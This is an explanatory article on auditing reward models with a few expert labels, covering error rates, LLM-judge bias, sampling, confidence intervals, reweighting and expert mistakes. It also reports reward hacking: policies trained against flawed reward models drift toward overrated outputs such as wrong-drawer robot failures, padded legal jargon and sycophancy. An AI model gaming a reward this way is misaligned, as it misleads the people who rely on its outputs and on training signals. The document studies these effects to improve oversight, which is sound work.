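# Auditing reward models with a small number of expert labels: sampling, estimation and error

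## Reward models, expert judgment and the example audit

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt. The score is meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which the language model writes many responses and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. People can't read every response produced in this training, so the score is used in place of human judgment. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of reward models on legal tasks, describes the reward model as a learned proxy for human preferences.

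An audit of a reward model measures how often the model is wrong, as judged by experts in the subject, such as doctors for medical answers and lawyers for legal ones. Experts' time is expensive, so an auditor can typically buy only a few dozen to a few hundred verdicts and must use them to estimate the error rate across thousands of outputs.

### How a reward model learns

The raw material is the comparison pair, which is one prompt with two responses, plus somebody's verdict on which response is better. A common recipe turns the two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, into a probability with an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

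$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred, and a response with a two-point lead has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.13 if the raters chose the response with the two-point lead and 2.13 if they chose the other one, and the larger penalty produces a larger correction. *LexReward* (2026) trains a family of Chinese legal reward models with this objective.

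Only the difference between scores enters the equation. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so an expert cannot confirm or dispute a single score of 3.1. An expert can check the reward model's pick, which is the response with the higher score. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines a reward model's preference the same way. An audit therefore estimates the error rate, which is the share of pairs in a stated pool on which the reward model's pick contradicts the expert's. The pool is the full set of pairs that the audit is meant to describe, and choosing it well is a separate problem. Picking by coin flip would give an error rate of 50% on average.

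Even a modest error rate can do damage, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories using scores from a grader about as strong as itself. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. The expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. At its best, the run achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. In a second setting, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans, the figure was 39%.

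### Lay preferences and expert verdicts

Most assistants serve the general public, and their developers collect preferences to suit that audience. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that training data for a reward model should reflect its intended audience, which can be extremely broad, and adds that raters with the expertise to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a widely used family of reward models, acknowledges that its human annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem. A lay rater can see that a medical answer is clear and well organised but may not know whether the dose it gives is right.

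In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which each group was internally unanimous. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their verdicts differed on 23.6% when ties are included. A reward model that copied the crowd perfectly would therefore have a 9.2% error rate on these pairs, measured against the experts. Over the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties within a group are broken. The two experts who judged the same pair also disagreed with each other about half the time.

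The gap can be wider on specialist material. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate machine-written hypotheses derived from the scientists' own recent papers. The team turned the ratings into pairs and tested three leading general-purpose reward models on them. The best, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, matched the scientists on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty, which is no better than guessing. A model trained on the scientists' own ratings reached 62%, 67% and 69% in biology. Part of that gain may reflect the scientists' taste, because they favoured ideas that resembled their own. The comparison also doesn't show that lay raters caused the gap, since ranking research hypotheses is far from what general reward models are trained to do.

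The same Skywork model did much better on law. On the 1,331 Chinese-language pairs that Huang and colleagues assembled, it picked the better answer 78% of the time, near the top of the 63% to 78% range for purpose-trained reward models. General language models prompted to judge the pairs did better still, up to 87% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures probably overstate every model's accuracy. The team kept only pairs that had a clear gap in quality and whose automatic ranking a human annotator confirmed, so the test excluded contested cases.

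A reward model's record in one specialist field is thus a poor guide to the next, and somebody has to buy expert labels in the field at hand. (An expert label is a domain expert's verdict on one comparison pair, which the audit takes as the reference.)

### What expert labels cost

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few projects to publish its labelling hours. The paper introduces a test set for models that judge whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. Three annotators independently read each of 1,128 recorded runs, screenshot by screenshot, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers settled the other 282 by discussion. The team then threw out 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019, and re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset, correcting 18 labels that the earlier checks had missed. The whole process took roughly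 800 human hours, or about 47 minutes per label kept.

Those annotators were computer-science graduate students, and a run of up to 100 steps takes longer to read than two answers to a question, so 47 minutes is high for a comparison pair. At the low end, the scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues took an average of 15 minutes to complete a survey covering five ideas, or three minutes per idea, with no second reader. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered its expert annotators $250 an hour, which is at the high end for price. At that rate, 200 labels would cost about $2,500 at three minutes each and about $39,000 at 47 minutes each.

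### Cheap labels

A tempting alternative to expert labels is a cheap label, a verdict that is affordable to collect for every pair. It can come from lay raters, another reward model, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to choose the better response.

Language-model judges agree closely with humans on some clinical tasks but not on others. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites high agreement on summaries of clinical text, a fairly constrained task. It also cites a multicentre study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling several judges into a jury helped little.

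Judges are a poor substitute for experts when their mistakes lean in one direction, because those mistakes don't cancel in a total as scattered ones tend to. Jha ran three open-weight judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave a consistent answer (2 to 4 points over all pairs). Different sources of cheap labels can also share a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that both reward models and language-model judges prefer vague answers more than humans do. When a reward model and a judge share this preference, they agree on the wrong response, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

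Adding judges does not get around this. Sun and colleagues found that their top judges got the same hard runs wrong, and a majority vote of three beat the best single judge by only about a point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but majority voting did not identify which one.

### The example audit

The following audit is fictional, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. A company has a reward model and a pool of 10,000 comparison pairs in a specialist field, and it can afford 200 expert labels. Labelling the whole pool would take 500 hours at three minutes a pair, and nearly 8,000 hours at the pace of *OSReward*. A language-model judge has already labelled all 10,000 pairs. For simplicity, the example has no ties and treats one expert's verdict on a pair as final.

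The judge and the reward model make the same pick on 8,000 pairs (group A) and opposite picks on the other 2,000 (group B).

| | Pairs | True error rate of the reward model | Reward model wrong | Reward model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: judge agrees | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 7,600 |
| Group B: judge disagrees | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 14% | 1,400 | 8,600 |

The auditor knows only the 8,000 and the 2,000 in the table, which require no expert. Every auditing method should recover the right answer, 14%, from 200 labels, and we can use the table to see how close each comes.

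If the auditor uses the judge as the reference instead of experts, the reported error rate is 20%, because the judge disagrees with the reward model on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. The true rate is 14%. The estimate wrongly counts 1,000 pairs in group B where the reward model was right, and it misses 400 pairs in group A where both systems picked the worse response. The judge is therefore wrong on 1,400 pairs, as many as the reward model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of the pool (14% of 14%), or some 200 pairs. The example has 400 because it assumes the shared leaning described above.

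Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. It needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, here 1,000 of 1,400, or 71%. Specificity is the share of sound picks that it leaves alone, 7,600 of 8,600, or 88%. Then

$$\text{judge's figure} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

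which for the example is 0.14 × 0.714 + 0.86 × 0.116 = 0.20. Lee and colleagues wrote it for judges that mark single answers correct or incorrect; Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same structure holds when the judge picks between two responses. The formula also gives the direction of the miss. With this judge, the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 29% and too low whenever it is above, so a bad reward model would look better than it is and a good one worse. Since only experts can supply the sensitivity and specificity, any correction has to spend some of the 200 labels.

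### Bias, variance and coverage

To assess an estimate, statisticians imagine many auditors repeating the same audit on the same pool. Bias is the difference between their average estimate and the true value. Every auditor who relies on the judge's labels reports 20%, so the bias is 20 − 14 = 6 percentage points.

Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. Suppose four auditors each send a different small random sample of pairs to experts and get estimates of 10%, 13%, 15% and 18%. The average is 14%, which suggests no bias. The differences from it are −4, −1, 1 and 4 points, and the variance is the mean of their squares, (16 + 1 + 1 + 16) / 4 = 8.5. Its square root, about 2.9 points, is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the average over repeated audits. In practice, an auditor runs only one audit and has to estimate the standard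 error from that audit's labels.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. The auditor who found 15% would report 15 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or 9.3% to 20.7%, which contains the true value of 14%. Another auditor with a less representative sample might find 21% and report 15.3% to 26.7%, which does not. Coverage is the share of repeated audits whose interval contains the true value. If 950 of 1,000 intervals contain 14%, coverage is 95%, which matches the stated level.

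Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) write in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* that crowd labels are plentiful but give biased estimates when used alone, while expert labels alone are scarce and give estimates with high variance. Their method combines the two sources in one statistical model, and Meta uses it to measure models in production.

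Variance is easier to deal with than bias because the width of the interval reflects variance but not bias. If the auditor put the judge's 10,000 labels into the standard formula as though experts had given them, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000) = 0.4 points and the 95% interval would run from 19.2% to 20.8%. That interval is far narrower than 200 expert labels could give, but its coverage is zero. With ten times as many judge labels and the same 20% flag rate, it would narrow to between 19.75% and 20.25% and still be six points from the true rate.

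## Deciding which error to measure and on which outputs

The 14% in the example audit is a plain error rate, in which every pair counts the same. Write $e_i = 1$ if the reward model is wrong on pair $i$, and $e_i = 0$ if it is right. For a pool of $N$ pairs,

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

This figure suits decisions about the whole pool, such as whether to use the reward model at all or whether it has worsened since the last audit. Other decisions need a different average, and the same 200 labels rarely give good estimates of two different averages.

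### Weighted errors, single domains and comparisons

Some mistakes cost more than others. A reward model that prefers the clumsier of two sound answers does little harm, but one that prefers unsafe advice may teach a language model to give it. To reflect this, the auditor assigns each pair a loss $\ell_i$, the damage that would follow if the wrong response won, and computes

$$\text{weighted error rate} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i e_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

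Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are high-stakes, and an error on one of them has a loss of 10, while an error on any other pair has a loss of 1. If the reward model is wrong on 300 of the high-stakes pairs and 1,100 of the rest, the unweighted error rate is 14%, but the weighted rate is (3,000 + 1,100) / (10,000 + 9,000) = 21.6%. A company deciding whether a reward model is safe enough to train on would want the weighted rate.

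Training itself may also weight some errors more than others. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a second model to check each response against a list of criteria. The reward is a sum over those criteria with positive and negative weights, so a count of correct verdicts doesn't measure the signal that training uses. One checker, GPT oss 20B, matched the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with it scored 0.37 on one medical test, while the model trained with Grok scored 0.46. Plesner and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Their reference judges were also language models, and some very weak checkers did harm training.

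A company that wants to know where it can rely on the reward model needs a rate for each domain $d$, computed over that domain's $N_d$ pairs:

$$\text{error rate in } d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i \in d} e_i$$

The plain error rate is the average of the per-domain rates, weighted by domain size, so a large easy domain can hide a small bad one. An average can also hide poor performance on one kind of failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score robots from camera images. In one task, a robot had to open the middle of several drawers. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. In about a sixth of the failures, the robot opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The other failures mostly involved little progress and were easy to mark down.

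To choose between two reward models, the auditor needs the difference between their error rates, where $e_i^{(1)}$ and $e_i^{(2)}$ record each model's mistakes on the same pair:

$$\text{difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i^{(1)} - e_i^{(2)}\right)$$

A pair on which both models pick the same response adds zero to this sum, so experts need to label only the pairs on which the models disagree.

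Which pairs need labels depends on which error the auditor wants to measure and on which outputs, so it is best to decide this before drawing the sample. If all 200 labels go to pairs on which two reward models differ, the auditor can say which model is better but not how often either is wrong across the whole pool. In a pool of 10,000 pairs, a domain with 100 pairs would get about two labels from a random draw of 200, so an auditor who cares about that domain has to reserve labels for it in advance. Choosing which domain to report after seeing the labels also makes false alarms more likely. If ten domains are all fine and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

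### Which outputs to judge

All four formulas average over a pool, and a different pool can change the answer as much as a different formula.

Pairs that resemble the training data are the easiest to get, because developers usually hold some back for testing. An error rate on them shows how well the reward model learned its raters' preferences, but it is a weaker guide to what happens when a language model trains on the scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a 2024 paper, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation data, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses during training. Large gaps in accuracy do seem to matter. In experiments from *Wasserstein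 Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), three reward models agreed with a held-out reference model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs, and the damage from training was most visible with the least accurate one.

If the reward model is steering a training run, the pool should consist of responses that the language model in training, called the policy, now writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define accuracy as agreement on pairs drawn from the current policy. The corresponding error rate goes out of date as the policy changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between this rate and the rate on the original comparison data the reward-model generalization gap.

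Some companies also use a reward model to choose the best of many drafts. Users see only the winner, so the auditor should pair the top-scored draft for each prompt with another draft and ask the expert which is better. Errors on the top-scored drafts also give some warning of problems in longer training, which pushes the policy towards the same high-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses reward models that rank everything correctly except the very best responses, whose order they reverse. With such a reward model, performance can look acceptable after light training and then collapse as the policy moves further from its starting point.

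### Why errors rise under optimisation

Choosing the drafts with the highest scores favors drafts whose scores are too high. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1 across drafts. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will score about 2.5 above the mean, and half of that will be error. Among randomly chosen drafts, the errors average zero.

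Training has a similar effect on the whole distribution of responses. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and for that setup the ideal end point has a simple form, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) and Luo and colleagues both use:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4. The formula doesn't include the expert's opinion, so the probability of an overrated response changes by the same factor as that of a good response with the same score.

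Luo and colleagues used this to explain the drawer experiment. Under a strong penalty, a kind of outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of everything it competes with. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, just under the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32. Training against the reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success left the wrong-drawer rate roughly unchanged. Comparing averages requires expert labels only for outputs of the untrained policy, between 120 and 512 of them in these studies. The comparison correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine studies, seven of them in advance. Luo and colleagues cite related work on language models that found the same condition for sycophancy, which is telling users what they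 want to hear.

Evidence from text supports the same conclusion, although much of it is indirect. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the score of a model trained on legal reasoning rose between steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 was 43 points below its starting level, and its answers had more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that nearly all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They caution that nobody has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much such fixed tests understate the errors a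 policy can exploit.

Ye and Benton tracked the agreement between their grader's scores and those of the stand-in expert through training. Agreement fell as training went on, and tended to fall faster for graders that were easier to exploit. Measuring it cleanly took on the order of 1,000 expert-scored samples, so an auditor with 200 labels couldn't measure it this way at every checkpoint.

### Carrying old labels over to a new pool

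Suppose the company in the example trains its language model with the reward model and then collects 10,000 fresh pairs from the new policy. The judge now agrees with the reward model on only 5,000 of them, so half the pool is in group A and half in group B. Even if the error rates within the groups are still 5% and 50%, the reward model is wrong on 250 + 2,500 = 2,750 pairs, or 27.5%. The reward model hasn't changed, but last month's 14% is correct only for the old pool and doesn't describe the new policy's outputs.

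The old labels are still useful. Say the original 200 fell exactly in line with the true rates, with 8 errors among 160 labels from group A and 20 errors among 40 from group B. Each label gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share:

| | Old share | New share | Weight | Errors found | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 8 | 5 |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |

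The weighted total is 55 errors in 200, or 27.5%, and required no new expert labels. This estimate is less precise than the original 14%, because half of its weight now comes from 40 labels. Its standard error is 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the original.

Ackermann and colleagues work with individual pairs instead of groups. If the probabilities of both responses, $a$ and $b$, are known under the old and new policies, the weight for a pair is

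$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

They use it to retrain a reward model on its old labels, but an auditor could use the same weight to average the old errors. This requires the old policy to have had some chance of producing any response the new one produces. Language models meet that condition in theory because they give every possible text a probability above zero, but in practice the weights become extreme. If the new policy makes each token 1% more likely, the weight for a pair of 300-token responses is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390, and a few labels determine most of the estimate.

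Ackermann and colleagues limit this problem by raising the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language experiments. That turns a weight of 390 into 1.006, which leaves almost no correction. Much of their improvement also came from a different change, measuring the drift penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In one summarisation test, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 59.6% under standard training to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Flattening the weights may be a sensible compromise when the goal is a better policy, but in an audit it reintroduces bias into the reported error rate.

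Group weights have a different weakness because they are valid only if the error rate inside each group has stayed the same. Suppose the new policy has learned a vague style that both the judge and the reward model overrate, and the error rate in group A has risen from 5% to 15%. The true rate for the new pool is now 32.5%, but reweighting the old labels still gives 27.5%. More old labels would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Gupta and Joshi report a change of this kind, in which the rejection rate fell within a single group, the wrong answers.

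The company can fix this by buying some new labels in group A, where it has been assuming the error rate without checking it. The chance of finding six or more errors among 50 new labels is only about 4% if the rate is still 5%, and 78% if it has risen to 15%.

### Reward Auditor and stability under rewording

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) tests whether a reward model stays confident when the same content appears in a different form. It measures confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the response the reference label prefers, and computes this for each pair before and after a change. Five of the changes affect the prompt: added emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a stray username, a stray web link, and typing errors. The other five rewrite the responses with synonyms, at greater length, in structured formatting, in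 another language, or in another language with structure and extra length.

For each pair, the drop in confidence is $\Delta_i$, the confidence before minus the confidence after. Two numbers summarise the drops:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}, \qquad t = \text{effect size} \times \sqrt{N}$$

If confidence falls by 0.03 on average across 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.3 and $t$ is 4.2. To check whether chance could produce a $t$ this large, the test flips the sign of each drop at random, recomputes $t$, and repeats this many times. If the change had no effect, drops and rises of the same size would be equally likely, and the real $t$ would be typical of the recomputed values. A reward model fails when the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance. Because ten tests per model would produce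 false alarms, Zang and colleagues also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

They audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a public set of comparison pairs, and counted 21 as failing on its chat questions, though their detailed results show a significant drop on at least one change for 22. Synonyms and translation hurt the models most. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the family that did well on Chinese law, had effect sizes of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. The models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

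Zang and colleagues then took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of changes. The policy trained on changed data tended to beat the other less often when the reward model's measured risk was higher (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes the correlation look stronger. GPT-5 was the judge and compared only policies trained with the same reward model, so the result concerns robustness and not the overall quality of the policies.

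An auditor with few labels can also test whether a reward model's preferences stay the same when the style of the responses changes. One expert verdict can be reused ten times, since the better response should still be better after a change of wording. That assumption is safe when the change adds a stray web link, but less safe when it lengthens a response, which can add mistakes or useful detail. The test gives early warning about style changes that a policy is likely to make in training, but it can't replace an error rate, because a reward model that preferred the wrong response in every pair, with the same confidence before and after each change, would pass.

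## What a simple random sample of expert labels can show

In the simplest audit, an expert labels 200 of the 10,000 pairs, drawn at random, and the estimated error rate is the share of those 200 on which the reward model's pick was wrong. Every pair has the same chance of selection, so over repeated audits the estimates average the true error rate, 14% in this example, however poor the judge or the reward model is. The margin of error is wide, though, and a more complex design is worth the extra effort only if it narrows that margin.

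### The precision of 200 labels

If the true error rate is $p$, a label that counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent labels divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{200}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

An auditor who finds 28 errors in 200 labels would report an error rate of 14% ± 4.8 percentage points, or 9.2% to 18.8%. If the true rate is 14%, about 95% of such audits would find between 19 and 37 errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

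With that interval, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 20%, but it can't tell whether the reward model meets a target of 10%. Changes over time are even harder to detect. The standard error of the difference between two separate audits is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.5 points, so the results must differ by about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate rose from 14% to 20%, a repeat audit with 200 new labels would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of showing a significant change.

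Two reward models are easier to compare, because one expert verdict tests both. Suppose their true error rates are 14% and 10%. With a separate sample of 200 pairs for each model, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points. When both models face the same pairs, Miller's formula subtracts the part of the noise that they share:

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

If the correlation $r$ between the models' errors is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, but the margin of error is still ±4.5 points, wider than the four-point gap between the models.

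To find how many labels a given margin $d$ requires, set $d$ equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The costs below use the $250 an hour and the fast and slow labelling speeds from the first section.

| Margin at a 14% error rate | Labels needed | Cost at 3 minutes each | Cost at 47 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 185 | $2,300 | $36,000 |
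| ±3 points | 514 | $6,400 | $101,000 |
| ±2 points | 1,156 | $14,500 | $226,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula also needs a guess at $p$, which the audit is meant to estimate. An auditor with no estimate can use 50%, which gives the largest sample size (about 384 labels for ±5 points), or can label a few dozen pairs first and plan from those. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that studies checking language-model judges against experts don't usually justify their sample sizes. Kim starts from the number of labels that humans alone would need, so any saving from cheap labels is easy to state.

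### When errors are rare

If the expert finds no errors in 200 pairs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 98% of the pool is unchecked. This happens because the formula computes the standard error from the observed error rate, which is zero. Samples with no errors are common when errors are rare. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of audits will find no errors, and all of their intervals will exclude the true rate. Coverage therefore can't exceed about 87%, even if the interval from every other audit contains the true rate.

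A direct calculation avoids the problem. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 200 random pairs is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. At any higher rate, the audit would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. When an audit finds no errors, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of labels.

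Even if the audit finds no errors, the example pool could contain about 150 bad pairs. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes about 600 labels without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. An auditor with 200 labels can't show that a dangerous kind of mistake happens less than once in a thousand pairs.

Two older methods give sensible intervals for any number of errors. Edwin Wilson's, from 1927, considers every possible true rate, computes the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rates for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

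$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true error rate that would give the auditor a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many errors as they did. Its upper limit is the true error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer.

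| Errors in 200 labels | Usual normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 28 | 9.2% to 18.8% | 9.9% to 19.5% | 9.5% to 19.6% |

The choice of interval hardly matters at 28 errors. At two errors, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is more than a percentage point below those of the other two intervals. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. Wilson's interval has close to 95% coverage on average but falls below that at some true rates, so the exact interval is safer for a claim that errors are rare. The upper limit for zero errors is 1.8% in the table and 1.5% in the one-sided calculation because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An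 auditor should choose between the one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the labels.

### Several pairs from one prompt

The formulas so far assume independent labels. But pools often contain many pairs built from the same prompt, and a reward model that misranks one pair of answers to a question about drug interactions will probably misrank others. If an auditor draws 40 prompts and labels five pairs from each, the 200 labels contain less information than 200 labels from separate prompts.

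How much less depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the errors on two pairs from the same prompt. If each label has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ labels from one prompt has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The term in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 labels give the same precision as 200 / 2.2, or about 91, randomly drawn labels. This number is the effective sample size, an idea that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.6 points and the margin from ±4.8 to ±7.1.

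A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller compared ordinary and corrected standard errors on three public tests, using results from Anthropic's models. On a maths test that asks each question in ten languages, the corrected error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on a reading test with many questions per passage and 1.10 on the third test.

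The correction is easy to compute when every prompt supplies the same number of pairs. The auditor works out the error rate for each of the 40 prompts, takes the standard deviation of those 40 numbers and divides it by √40. The auditor can also resample whole questions many times and measure how much the result varies, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases of one question. The same paper cites Messing's finding that typical reported standard errors for language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes these clustered standard errors from a table of results.

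If every label takes the same amount of expert time, the auditor should take one pair from each of 200 prompts. When the prompt is a long case file, though, further pairs from the same file may take less time because the expert has already read it. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to read a file and 2 minutes to judge each pair. Labeling one pair from each of 200 files takes 40 hours. In the same time, the expert could judge five pairs from each of 120 files. Those 600 labels have an effective sample size of 273, so clustering is the better use of the expert's time, as long as the auditor reports the effective sample size.

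### When experts make mistakes

The example has so far treated every expert verdict as final, but experts sometimes misread a response or remember a guideline wrongly. Suppose an expert errs on 10% of pairs, whether or not the reward model is right. Of the 1,400 pairs on which the reward model is wrong, the expert would clear 140 by mistake. Of the 8,600 on which it is right, the expert would wrongly fault 860. The audit would measure 1,260 + 860 = 2,120 errors, or 21% instead of 14%. If $e$ is the expert's mistake rate,

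$$\text{measured rate} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

The formula for the judge's figure in the first section applies here, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. Expert mistakes distort the estimate most when the reward model's real errors are rare. If the expert errs on 10% of pairs, a perfect reward model would appear to make about 20 errors in 200 labels, so the expert's labels can't confirm an error rate of 1%.

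One remedy is to have three experts label each pair and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and the probability of that is $3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 2.8\%$. The measured rate falls to about 16%. But 200 labels now cover only 67 pairs, so the standard error rises from 2.9 points to 4.5.

The auditor can instead keep 200 pairs with one label each and correct the result by solving the formula for $p$:

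$$p = \frac{\text{measured rate} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.212 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.14$$

Dividing by 0.8 also increases the standard error, from 2.9 points to 3.6. If the expert were wrong 40% of the time, the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error would be five times the original 2.9 points. Some judgments may be about that unreliable. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that the reliability of a single crowdworker's rating fell to zero on most of the qualities rated, at least under a statistical model that ignored differences between raters.

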